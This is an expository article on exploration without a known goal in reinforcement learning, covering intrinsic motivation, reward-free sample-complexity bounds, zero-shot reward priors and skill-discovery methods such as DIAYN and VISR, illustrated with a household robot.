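# Exploring Without a Known Goal, and What Should Count as Interesting

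## What does it mean to explore without a goal?

Exploration without a known goal is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Usually an engineer first chooses what to reward, such as winning at chess or lifting a cup with a robot arm, and the program then searches for behaviour that earns the reward. Sometimes, though, the program can start acting before anyone has chosen the reward. The problem is what it should do in that time to prepare for a later task.

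Preparing this way is attractive because one period of learning might serve many tasks. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a learner with a broad set of reusable skills, which it can combine to solve each new problem instead of starting from its most basic movements. Barto thinks this is a major reason why humans benefit so much from their long childhood. Choosing the skills is difficult because the learner cannot acquire all of them and does not know what it will need them for.

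### States, actions and rewards

Researchers call the learner an agent. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning the current situation, and takes an action, which may change the state. For a household robot, the state might include where the robot is standing and whether the tap is running, and the actions might include rolling forward or closing the gripper. Often the agent sees only part of the state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, notes that the same picture of a door could come from many different places, and the right action may differ between them.

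A reward function defines a task for an agent by giving a number to each situation or action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed. The simplest kind of task is a goal, where the reward is 1 when the agent reaches a particular state and 0 otherwise. Some tasks, such as keeping a kitchen clean, have no final state, but goals are enough to state the problem.

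To compare policies, one needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The standard measure is the value of a policy π from a starting state s:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all random outcomes while the agent follows π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, and the quicker route has the higher value. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state, and reinforcement learning usually aims to find such a policy.

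The value of a policy depends on both the reward function and the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions (for example, whether the left knob lights the back burner). An agent can learn the dynamics without a reward. If it learns them well enough, it can calculate a good policy once someone specifies a reward, without further experiment. Murphy sets out the standard methods for doing this when the world is small and its dynamics are known. If an agent couldn't learn the dynamics separately from the reward, there would be little point in letting it explore before it has a task.

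### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Extrinsic reward comes from the agent's final task, the one people will judge it by. Intrinsic reward is computed by the agent from its own learning or experience, with no outside task. For example, a robot might get an extrinsic reward for each dish it washes and an intrinsic reward for each object it touches for the first time. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds the condition that the agent may use only what it observes during its lifetime, not hidden facts about its environment.

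The same learning methods work for both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. A designer can replace $r_t$ in the formula above with an intrinsic reward and let the agent maximise the sum. The agent in *CIG* (2026) has no extrinsic reward at all, and its intrinsic reward is meant to lead it to the observations that reveal most about the unknown dynamics. The two kinds of reward differ in purpose. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020) describes extrinsic rewards as defining the task and capturing the designer's preferences, and intrinsic rewards as signals that help the agent learn. An agent can therefore earn a high intrinsic reward and still be useless when it is given a task.

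The idea came from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow used the term "intrinsic motivation" to describe rhesus monkeys working for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. Their behavior was hard to explain with Clark Hull's drive theory, which traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger. Daniel Berlyne later argued that novelty, surprise and complexity attract animals in their own right, most strongly at moderate levels, and around 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton brought versions of curiosity into reinforcement learning. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no reward, in which two buttons made a puppet appear under different amounts of visual noise. The monkeys tended to choose the button that produced an intermediate amount, consistent with Berlyne's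 view.

An internal motive is not always intrinsic. *How Can We Define Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) illustrates the difference with a child doing homework. If the child works to avoid punishment, the motive is external and extrinsic. If the child works in the hope of a dream job, the motive is internal but still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. The motive is intrinsic only if the child enjoys the maths. Similarly, when a robot rewards itself for keeping its battery charged, the reward is internal but not intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan propose that an intrinsic reward should depend on comparing pieces of information with one another, such as what the agent expected and what it saw, and never on what the information means. A reward for surprise therefore qualifies, whatever the surprise is about, but a reward based on hunger does not.

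Barto doubts that there is a clean line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. He places rewards on a continuum according to how directly they help an animal survive. Eating helps directly, while play helps indirectly and with less certainty. He reports some support from simulations in which Singh and colleagues searched for the reward functions that would leave agents fittest across many environments. A function that rewarded generally useful behaviour could do better than one that rewarded only the basic requirements of survival. The line is easier to draw for an agent waiting for its task than for an animal, because the extrinsic reward is specified at a definite moment. But as with animals, an intrinsic reward is worth having only if it is linked, however indirectly, to later rewards.

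### A robot alone for a week

Suppose a household robot arrives a week before its owner decides what it is for. The owner goes away, and for seven days the robot is free to do anything it can in the house. Then the owner comes back and gives it a job, and from then on only that job counts.

The house holds a panel of twenty switches, a screen, a toolbox and a kitchen. Flipping a switch moves it and does nothing else. The screen shows random static, so watching it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame. The toolbox has a difficult latch that the robot will fumble at first but could learn to open with practice. The kitchen has a stove, water, knives and food, and most changes to one of them affect another.

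The robot starts out knowing none of this, and can only learn that the panel has no effect by flipping some switches and seeing that nothing else changes. Even then it cannot rule the panel out, because any pattern of switches is a possible goal. A reward function that gives 1 when switches 3, 8 and 15 are up and the rest are down is as well formed as one that gives 1 for a boiled egg.

Most people would call that pattern a pointless target, meaning a goal whose pursuit helps with no task the agent is likely to face. Whether a target is pointless therefore depends on which tasks are likely. An owner who plans to wire the panel to the lights next month might want exactly that pattern, and the robot can't rule out such an owner by studying the switches.

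### If any reward may come

The robot can't prepare for everything in seven days. Twenty switches, each up or down, make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, patterns. Even if the robot flipped one switch every second and never repeated a pattern, it would need about twelve days to show each pattern once.

Now suppose the kitchen allows for a thousand different dishes, and there are about a thousand times as many switch patterns. If the robot treats every dish and every pattern as equally likely to be its job, and divides the week evenly among them, it spends a little under ten minutes practicing cooking. Adding ten more switches would cut that to about half a second, even though the owner's wishes haven't changed.

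Splitting time evenly is a crude way to prepare. A robot that has learned to flip each switch can set any pattern, so it doesn't need a million separate lessons. The practice and memory it needs to be ready for every reward depend on how much each lesson teaches about the others. But when the panel and the kitchen compete for practice time or for room in the robot's memory, equal weighting gives the panel priority.

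Working systems have a similar problem. One common way to train an agent without a task is to treat everything it observes as a potential goal and teach it to reach any state. According to *Scaling Goal-Based Exploration via Pruning Proto-Goals*, these methods often over-explore in large environments or perform poorly because the goals interfere with one another.

Equal treatment has advantages. Nobody has to guess what the owner wants, and an owner with unusual tastes gets the same service as one who wants something ordinary, like dinner.

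### If some tasks matter more than others

The other half of the problem is that if tasks aren't treated equally, something has to rank them. The owner hasn't said which tasks matter, but the robot's designer could write down a reward prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions that may turn up later. It would give cooking a high probability and switch patterns a probability close to zero. But the more the designer can put into the prior, the less unknown the goal is, and a designer who could list the owner's likely jobs might as well train the robot on those jobs.

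Failing that, the robot needs an intrinsic reward, which is a ranking it can compute for itself from what it has seen and learned. Using one is a bet that things which are new, learnable or controllable also tend to be useful to somebody. Under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, an intrinsic reward ignores the meaning of what the agent perceives, but the owner's job will depend on that meaning. Dinner, for example, matters because people eat it, and the robot can't learn this by comparing its predictions with its camera images.

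Researchers also differ over what the robot should have gained by the end of its week. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) ask what it means for an agent to behave intelligently with no extrinsic task. They answer that experience is valuable to the extent that it supports a world model, an internal model that predicts the outcomes of actions and can guide later behaviour. They tested 24 intrinsic objectives in the same learning system, letting each agent gather experience for a million steps in simulated bodies and five million in a game of gathering and crafting. They then measured how well the resulting model supported control of particular tasks, either with no practice on the task or after a little.

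Barto would put skills first. On this view, prediction is useful only because it helps with control, and an agent needs to model only as much of the world as its skills require. Barto contrasts this with Schmidhuber's position that intrinsic motivation exists to improve the predictive model, and leaves the dispute open. The two aims are different, since a robot might predict exactly how an egg will break without being able to hold one.

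*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) looks at the evidence the agent has collected, including evidence about interactions it never performed. A robot that looked behind the panel and saw that no wires ran from it would have learned what all million patterns do without setting any of them. It would have explored almost nothing if we counted only the states it visited.

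### Candidate rankings

Interestingness is the usual word for whatever quality makes something worth exploring, and the proposals differ on what that quality is. The search for one is older than most of the methods: Barto mentions AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, which directed its search by rules of thumb about what was interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, who review many of the current proposals, point out that interestingness need not belong to an object taken by itself. It can depend on how the object relates to what the learner already knows, so that the latch on the toolbox might be interesting on Monday and dull by Thursday. The main candidates are these:

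- Novelty: explore whatever the agent has met least often.
- Surprise: explore whatever the agent's model predicts worst. (The screen of static is in the house because of this one.)
- Learning progress: practise whatever the agent is getting better at fastest.
- Control: seek out situations in which the agent's actions have the most influence over what it will later observe, a quantity that researchers call empowerment.
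- Human judgement: ask people, or a language model that has learned from what people write, what would be worth trying next.

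## How much exploration does readiness for every reward take?

An agent that treats all tasks as equally important has to prepare for every reward function. Researchers now know almost exactly how much experience this takes in worlds with a modest number of states.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts and records the states it visits, the actions it takes and what follows, but it sees no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from its records alone, without acting again. It may then receive many more reward functions, and whoever picks them may be looking for gaps in what it has learned.

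The world has S states and A actions. Experience comes in episodes of H steps, and the world resets after each one. Without resets, one bad action could destroy the agent or permanently shut it out of part of the world. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H, and there is no discount factor. A policy is ε-optimal if its average total reward is within ε of the best possible. The sample complexity is the number of exploration episodes the agent needs before it can, with high probability, compute an ε-optimal policy for whatever reward it is given. It doesn't include the computation the agent must do once the reward arrives.

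### Gathering one dataset for every reward

Wandering at random is a bad way to explore because it can take exponentially long to reach distant states. Other states are almost out of reach whatever the agent does. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy world of five states, in which even the best policy reaches one of the states only once in a million episodes. An agent that spent all its time trying to reach that state would gain almost nothing, since the state can add at most H/1,000,000 to the average reward.

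They therefore ignore such states. A state is significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, and they set δ to ε/(2SH²). They ignore at most SH combinations of state and step, each of which comes up with probability below δ and can reduce the total reward by at most H. Together these reduce the expected reward by less than SH²δ, which is ε/2.

The algorithm then works as follows:

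1. For each state and each step, invent a reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it for a fixed number of episodes, and keep the policies it tries. The best policy for this invented reward is the one most likely to reach the state.
2. Alter these policies so that the agent picks an action at random when it arrives, which gets every action tried there.
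3. Put all the policies into one pool. For each further episode, draw one at random, follow it and record what happens.
4. Estimate from the records how often each action in each state led to each next state.
5. When a reward function arrives, compute a good policy for the estimated world by standard planning.

An agent that draws from the pool divides its time among many targets but neglects none of them. Jin and colleagues proved that it tries each action in each significant state at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as the policy that would do so most often.

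One dataset is enough for every reward function because the reward doesn't affect how the world responds to the agent's actions. With enough data, the estimated model gives every policy a value within ε of its true value under any reward function. An agent planning with this model may undervalue the best policy by up to ε, overvalue the policy it picks by up to ε, and lose up to another ε if its planning is approximate, so its total loss is at most 3ε.

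### Where the extra factor of S comes from

Jin and colleagues showed that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough to prepare an agent for every reward, ignoring logarithmic factors and a further term that becomes negligible as ε shrinks. They also showed that every method needs at least about H²S²A/ε² in the worst case. An agent that knows its one reward in advance needs about H²SA/ε². Ignoring powers of H, preparing for every reward takes S times as many episodes.

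Suppose an action can lead to any of 1,000 next states, all about equally likely. If the agent knows the reward, it needs only one number about this action, the average value of the next states. If those values lie between 0 and 1, the agent can estimate the average from 100 tries with a typical error of 0.04 or less, whether there are 1,000 next states or ten.

If the reward comes later, the agent needs all 1,000 probabilities. An adversary could compare the agent's estimates with the true probabilities and place rewards on the next states whose probability the agent has overestimated. Each error is tiny, but these errors add up instead of cancelling. After n tries the typical error in one probability is about $\sqrt{1/(1000n)}$, so the 1,000 errors add up to roughly $\sqrt{1000/n}$. To hold the adversary's gain to 0.04, the agent needs about 100,000 tries, 1,000 times as many as before.

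The proof of the lower bound uses the same basic idea. It starts with a single state from which each action leads to many end states with nearly equal probabilities, then joins roughly S such states as the leaves of a tree. The agent has to learn the outcome probabilities of A actions in each of these states, and each action has roughly S possible outcomes, so there are roughly S²A probabilities to learn.

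### A fixed list of rewards

Often the agent only has to prepare for a fixed list of tasks it hasn't seen, rather than for rewards chosen by an adversary. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) shows that the amount of data needed to prepare for N such tasks grows with the logarithm of N. A longer list gives the agent more chances to be badly wrong about some task, but the chance of a large error falls exponentially as data accumulates, so doubling the list adds only a fixed amount to the data required. The paper also proves that the logarithm is unavoidable if the agent never sees the reward functions and has only noisy samples of the rewards.

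Their proof that this much data is enough had a flaw. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, pointed it out and noted that the obvious repair would bring back the extra factor of S. They offered a different algorithm that needs about log(N)·H⁴SA/ε² episodes when ε is small. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, then got the figure down to H³SA/ε² for any list whose length is at most polynomial in S, A and H. That is the same order as for one known reward. (Li and colleagues call this kind of problem reward-agnostic and keep "reward-free" for the version with every reward. Zhang and colleagues draw the line elsewhere: they call a problem task-agnostic if the agent gets only samples of the rewards, and reward-free if it gets the reward functions themselves.)

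The logarithm also accounts for the factor of S. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues relies on a collection of rewards whose size is exponential in S, so its logarithm is proportional to S. The natural logarithm of a million rewards is about 14. With 1,000 states, the number of rewards would need to be 435 digits long for its logarithm to match the number of states. Past some point, a longer list makes no difference if the agent will get the exact reward functions, because rewards that differ slightly have nearly the same good policies.

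So readiness for every goal takes much less exploration than readiness for every reward. If a goal means reaching one particular state at one particular step, there are only SH goals, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a list of this length increases the exploration needed only logarithmically. The extra exploration is needed for rewards that put arbitrary values on arbitrary collections of states.

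### Tightening the bounds

Jin and colleagues had left a gap of a factor of H³ between the number of episodes known to be enough and the number known to be necessary. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) removed one factor of H with a simpler method. The agent keeps an upper bound on the error in its value estimates, for any policy and any reward, and heads for wherever that bound is largest instead of aiming for one state at a time. It stops when the bound at the starting state falls to ε/2.

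*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) removed another factor, reaching H³S²A/ε². Exploring agents commonly get a bonus for rarely tried actions, and this bonus usually shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after n tries. To their surprise, Ménard and colleagues found that a bonus shrinking as 1/n gives a better guarantee when there is no reward to collect during exploration. Li and colleagues matched their bound in 2023 with a different algorithm and conjectured that no method could beat it.

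Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved the conjecture for worlds whose dynamics may change from one step of the episode to the next. In their hard example, the agent can wait in its starting state and leave whenever it likes. Since the odds differ at each step, it has to learn them separately for every possible time of departure, and this supplies the missing factor of H. For such worlds the leading terms, without constants and logarithms, are now these:

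| Rewards to prepare for | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that every method needs in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | H³SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| A fixed list of polynomial length | H³SA/ε², for small enough ε | H³SA/ε² |
| Every reward | H³S²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |

In a world with S = 1,000, A = 10 and H = 10, if ε is 0.1, or 1% of the maximum total reward per episode, the leading terms give a billion episodes for one known reward and a trillion for every reward. At one episode per second, that is about 32 years and 32,000 years, respectively. Both figures are rough because they omit constants, but the example is meant to show the ratio of 1,000.

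The condition on ε in the middle row is severe. According to Ridel and Cohen, the guarantee of Li and colleagues also contains a term of H⁶A⁴S⁴/ε. In the example this term is 10²³ episodes, and it stays larger than the leading term until ε falls to about 10⁻¹⁵. Ridel and Cohen designed an algorithm that cuts the extra term to H⁴S²A/ε, but that is still a trillion episodes in the example, no better than preparing for every reward. The full saving appears only once ε is below 1/(SH), or 0.0001. An algorithm may do better in practice than its guarantee, and nobody has shown that the extra term is necessary. For now, the proven advantage of having a short list is mostly limited to very high accuracy.

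### When states resemble one another

All these bounds treat each state as a separate thing to learn about, as if burning toast on Monday taught the robot nothing about burning toast on Tuesday. The simplest way to let states share lessons is to describe each combination of state and action by d numbers, called features. In a linear world, both the dynamics and the reward are weighted sums of these features:

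$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s') \rangle, \qquad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h \rangle$$

Here φ(s,a) is the list of features, which the agent knows from the start. The weights $\mu_h$ determine where actions lead at step h, and the agent has to learn them. The weights $\theta_h$ define the reward, and the agent receives them later.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved that about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough in such a world, however many states it has. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, improved this to d²H⁵/ε². They also proved that an agent with one known reward can need d²H²/ε². Apart from powers of H, then, preparing for every reward takes no more episodes in the worst case than learning with one known reward. This is partly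 because a single reward can already take many episodes, since in the worst linear world knowing the reward doesn't let the agent skip any exploration. These bounds help only when there are few features. If each of the 10,000 combinations of state and action in the example above has its own feature, d² is 100 million, ten times S²A.

"Every reward" also now means only every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. If the household robot's features record whether an egg is boiled but ignore the switches, none of these reward functions can reward a pattern of switches. Whoever chose the features has already ranked the tasks by deciding that such patterns don't matter.

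The features must also describe how the world works, which is a strong assumption. Wang and colleagues considered a weaker one, that only the value of acting optimally is a weighted sum of the features. Reward-free exploration can then take exponentially many episodes, even in a world with no randomness, where an agent that knows the reward would need only polynomially many. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) warns against applying the linear bounds to whatever features a deep network happens to produce. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes the linear form and obtains near-optimal bounds for a broad class of kernels, which are functions that measure how alike two situations are.

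Wu and colleagues assume structure in the rewards but allow arbitrary dynamics. Their example is a self-driving car whose passengers all care about the same few things, such as a steady ride and quick acceleration, but weigh them differently. If every future reward is a weighted mix of d known objectives, the extra factor falls from S to the smaller of d and S, even if the agent doesn't know the weights. With 1,000 states and five objectives, the factor is about five instead of 1,000. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies a similar family of rewards for an agent with a simulator, which lets it test any action in any state without first having to get there.

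### Cheap in rewards, expensive in states

Readiness for every reward function takes S times as much exploration as readiness for one, where S is the number of states, even though there are infinitely many reward functions. Steier describes the extra exploration as an investment recovered over later tasks. If a robot explored from scratch for each new job, S jobs would take about as much exploration as one reward-free run. In a world of 1,000 states, the reward-free run would therefore break even at about the thousandth job, and a robot that only ever gets one job would have explored a thousand times as much as it needed to.

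S is enormous in most worlds. The twenty switches alone have 1,048,576 states. With 20 actions, one for flipping each switch, S²A is about 22 trillion, even before the factors for H and ε. The panel does nothing, but it also multiplies the number of states in the rest of the house. If the kitchen by itself has 1,000 states, the kitchen and the panel together have about a billion, because boiling an egg with switch 3 up counts as a different situation from boiling it with switch 3 down. Since the bound grows with S², the panel multiplies the kitchen's bound by about a trillion for a robot that must be ready for every reward.

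These are worst-case figures, and a panel of switches is far from the worst case. If the robot knew that flipping a switch always has the same result, it could try each action once in each state, though at one flip per second this would still take eight months. Bounds that depend on the particular world are harder to find. Russo and Pacchiano (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*, derived one for the related problem of evaluating given policies under a set of rewards.

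Knowing that the switches are independent saves the robot even more learning. It has only four cases to learn for each switch (up or down, flipped or left alone), or 80 in all, compared with 21 million combinations of state and action. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) covers agents that do receive rewards, in worlds that divide into parts in this way. The amount of learning depends on the size of the description of the parts, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. But the agent has to know beforehand how the world divides, and working out the best policy can still take exponentially long.

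Some evidence suggests that exploring without favoring any reward also hurts performance in practice. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied reward-free learning to tasks in which users weigh several objectives differently. Without modification, the approach performed poorly compared with methods built for such tasks, probably because the agent didn't prioritize the states that mattered for those objectives. The proposed fix was to sample preferences during exploration and direct the agent towards states that scored well under them.

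## What does an agent learn when all rewards count equally?

With good data, we still have to decide what an agent should learn from it. The bounds in the last section cover only exploration and allow unlimited computation once the agent knows the reward. Real agents have limited memory and training time, and some must act as soon as they know the reward. Those agents have to prepare their behaviour in advance, and they can account for only some of the differences between rewards.

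Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains an agent without rewards so that it has a policy as soon as someone specifies a reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) rules out further training, planning or heavy computation at that point. Many methods do use rewards during training, but they generate them at random, so these rewards contain no information about the later task.

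### Scoring an agent on a reward prior

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, works out what an agent should learn if its score is its average performance over a reward prior β. When a reward function r arrives, the agent uses a rule Φ to condense it into a task code z, which is a short list of numbers. It then follows π_z, the policy it has stored for that code. Its score is

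$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\left[V_r^{\pi_{\Phi(r)}}(s_0)\right]$$

One can compute this by drawing a reward function from the prior, finding its code, running the matching policy from a random starting state, and averaging the value over many draws.

An agent with unlimited memory could store the best policy for every reward function. With a short code, many reward functions have to share a policy, and the agent has to learn which ones to lump together. Ollivier proved that the best policy for a code is the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards that share it:

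$$r_z(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s) \mid \Phi(r) = z\right]$$

A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states it visits, so averaging that value over many reward functions gives the same result as computing it once for the average reward.

Suppose two equally likely owners share a code. One values an omelette at 10 and a curry at 0, the other has these values reversed, and both value soup at 6. The average is 5 for the omelette, 5 for the curry and 6 for the soup, so the robot makes soup every time, even though it is neither owner's favourite. Uncertainty about the reward doesn't lead the agent to vary its behaviour. If it can reach the state with the highest average reward, it goes there and stays.

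### Four ways to treat rewards equally

There are infinitely many reward functions and several reasonable ways to avoid favouring any of them. Ollivier considers four priors. In the formulas, ρ(s) is the share of the agent's data that comes from state s.

- White noise: the reward in each state is an independent random draw, with $\beta(r) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[r(s)^2]\right)$.
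- Smooth: the reward tends to change little from one step to the next, with $\beta(r) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[(r(s_t)-r(s_{t+1}))^2] - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\mathbb{E}[r(s)^2]\right)$. The small constant α keeps the overall level of the reward from growing without limit.
- Goal-reaching: the agent's data supplies a random goal $s^*$. The reward is $1/\rho(s^*)$ there and 0 everywhere else.
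- Scattered: the agent's data supplies k random goals, and the reward is $c_k\,(w_1 g_1 + \dots + w_k g_k)$. Each $g_i$ is the goal-reaching reward for one of these goals, each $w_i$ is a random weight, and $c_k$ sets the scale.

The scattered prior is the same as the goal-reaching prior when there is only one goal and its weight is 1. If the weights are Gaussian and suitably scaled, the prior approaches white noise as the number of goals grows.

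A white noise prior is the most literal way to let all rewards count equally, because each state's reward is independent of every other's. Under this prior, a robot that finds out its owner likes a boiled egg with switch 3 up would learn nothing about whether the owner likes the same egg with switch 3 down.

A common way to compute a task code is to describe each state by features φ(s) and find the weights z that bring z·φ(s) closest to the reward. Successor features are a policy's expected discounted totals of these features. An agent that has learned them can multiply them by z to get the policy's value for a new reward, with no new experience. Ollivier proved that when rewards are drawn from white noise, the average of the rewards that share a code z is exactly z·φ(s). Methods that use successor features this way therefore have an implicit white-noise prior.

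### Two states out of a hundred

Ollivier also solved the case of an agent with a single feature. Suppose there are 100 states, the agent can jump to any of them and stay there, and the rewards are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one feature, the task code is a single number.

The best feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero in the remaining 98. The code then gives the difference between the rewards in those two states. The agent goes to whichever has the higher reward and ignores the other 98.

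The larger of two independent draws averages 1/√π, or about 0.56 standard deviations. The largest of 100 averages about 2.5, so the agent earns less than a quarter of what the best state would give it. It would do worse with a broader feature. If it compared the average reward of 50 states with that of the other 50 and went to a state in the better half, it would earn only about 0.08, because the average of 50 independent rewards is only weakly correlated with any one of them. With nine features, the agent can compare ten states and earn about 1.5 on average, but it still ignores the other 90.

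Making the prior smoother, so that the reward in one state carries information about its neighbours, only changes which two states the one-feature agent checks. Under any Gaussian prior, it still checks two states and goes to the better one. If the rewards in two states have correlation c, the better one averages √((1−c)/π), which is 0.56 when c is 0 but only 0.18 when c is 0.9. The agent therefore gains little from checking two neighbours, and picks two states far apart. Ollivier's argument covers any world in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, provided it hardly discounts the future.

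By contrast, a single number is enough for perfect performance under the goal-reaching prior. The feature can take a different value in each of the 100 states, so the code identifies the goal.

The narrow features are the correct answer to the problem as posed, but Ollivier suggests that Gaussian priors are a poor match for "interesting" rewards. People rarely value each possible state of their house independently of the others. A household robot with one feature and a white-noise prior might check only how much its owner values one pattern of switches and one half-cooked egg, then produce whichever the owner values more.

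### Skills picked with equal probability

Skill discovery trains an agent on a set of policies, called skills, without writing down a reward prior. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method known as DIAYN. At the start of each episode the agent picks one of its skills at random, each with the same probability p(z), and follows it. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and estimates the probability q(z|s) that skill z is running. The agent's intrinsic reward is

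$$\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

With 50 skills, this reward is about 3.9 when the discriminator is certain and correct, and 0 when it does no better than chance. The agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly. A skill that includes random movements is easy to recognise only if it stays well away from the others, so the bonus pushes the skills apart.

DIAYN learned to make a simulated cheetah run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, though never in a straight line. Some skills solved standard test tasks even though the agent had never received those tasks' rewards.

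The equal probabilities matter because they give every skill the same expected amount of training, as Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*. An earlier method instead learned how often to pick each skill. Skills that were already distinctive got most of the practice, and the method soon used only a handful. Lintunen and colleagues doubt that people choose goals uniformly at random, except perhaps when they have no prior information.

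Practising every skill equally doesn't determine which skills the agent learns. In the robot's house, fifty switch patterns would earn the highest recognition reward, since the discriminator could identify each one from the panel. Fifty dishes could earn no more and are much harder to make. Eysenbach and colleagues found that prior knowledge helps. When they let the discriminator see only the ant's centre of mass, the agent learned skills for moving around and did better on a navigation task. Hiding the panel from the robot's discriminator would work the same way, but someone would have to decide that the panel didn't matter. In *VendiRL*, Lintunen (2025) argues that any diversity objective commits the agent to one idea of what counts as different, and that users often supply knowledge of later tasks when they choose the objective, the features and the number of skills.

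*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced VISR, which combines skill discovery with successor features. The agent draws a task code w uniformly from all directions and trains a policy on the reward φ(s)·w. It then adjusts the features φ so that w is easier to infer from the states the policy visits. The features are meant to capture what the agent can control, in the hope that any "reasonable" task will depend on it. After 250 million steps without reward and 100,000 with reward, VISR reached human level on 12 of 57 Atari games. According to *APS* (2021), inefficient exploration limits VISR's use on harder tasks.

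Ollivier showed that, apart from a difference in scaling, VISR optimises average performance under a white-noise reward prior, though it wasn't designed to. This connects skill discovery to the two-state agent. VISR raises a feature wherever the policy already goes, which draws the policy there even more strongly. This produces distinct skills but can also make them too narrow.

### How many skills can the agent learn?

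In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied an idealised form of skill discovery that makes the visited states as informative as possible about which skill is running. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The achievable combinations of shares form a solid with flat faces. Every corner is optimal for some reward, and every reward that depends only on the state has at least one optimal corner.

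They proved that all the skills lie at corners, so each is the best possible response to some reward. But there are at most S distinct skills, where S is the number of states, and training the agent to learn more than that only produces duplicates. The solid can have as many as $A^S$ corners, where A is the number of actions. A world with ten states and four actions therefore allows at most ten distinct skills but can have up to 1,048,576 corners.

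The agent learns at most S skills, where S is the number of states, because at the optimum every skill is equally far from the average of all the skills. That average has S−1 free coordinates, and the common distance is one more unknown, so S skills are enough to determine both. Another skill could be at the same distance only by coincidence, which the proof assumes doesn't happen. The agent may also learn fewer than S skills, as in an example with three states and only two skills.

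An agent that responds to a new reward by picking the best of its skills will therefore do poorly on many rewards. It can practice all its skills equally and still lack almost every policy that some reward would require.

### Equal treatment and the worst case

Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal defence of treating tasks uniformly. In their setting nobody tells the agent its goal. It must try different final states, one per episode, until one of them earns a reward, and then it returns there every time. If the goal is g with probability p(g) and the agent's exploration ends in g with probability q(g), the average number of episodes it needs to find the goal is

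$$\sum_g \frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

If the agent knows p, it minimises this sum by making q(g) proportional to the square root of p(g). If it doesn't know p and wants the lowest average search time in the worst case, it should make q uniform. With n possible goals, a uniform search takes n episodes on average to reach each one. Any other search visits some goal less than once every n episodes on average, so it takes longer to reach that goal.

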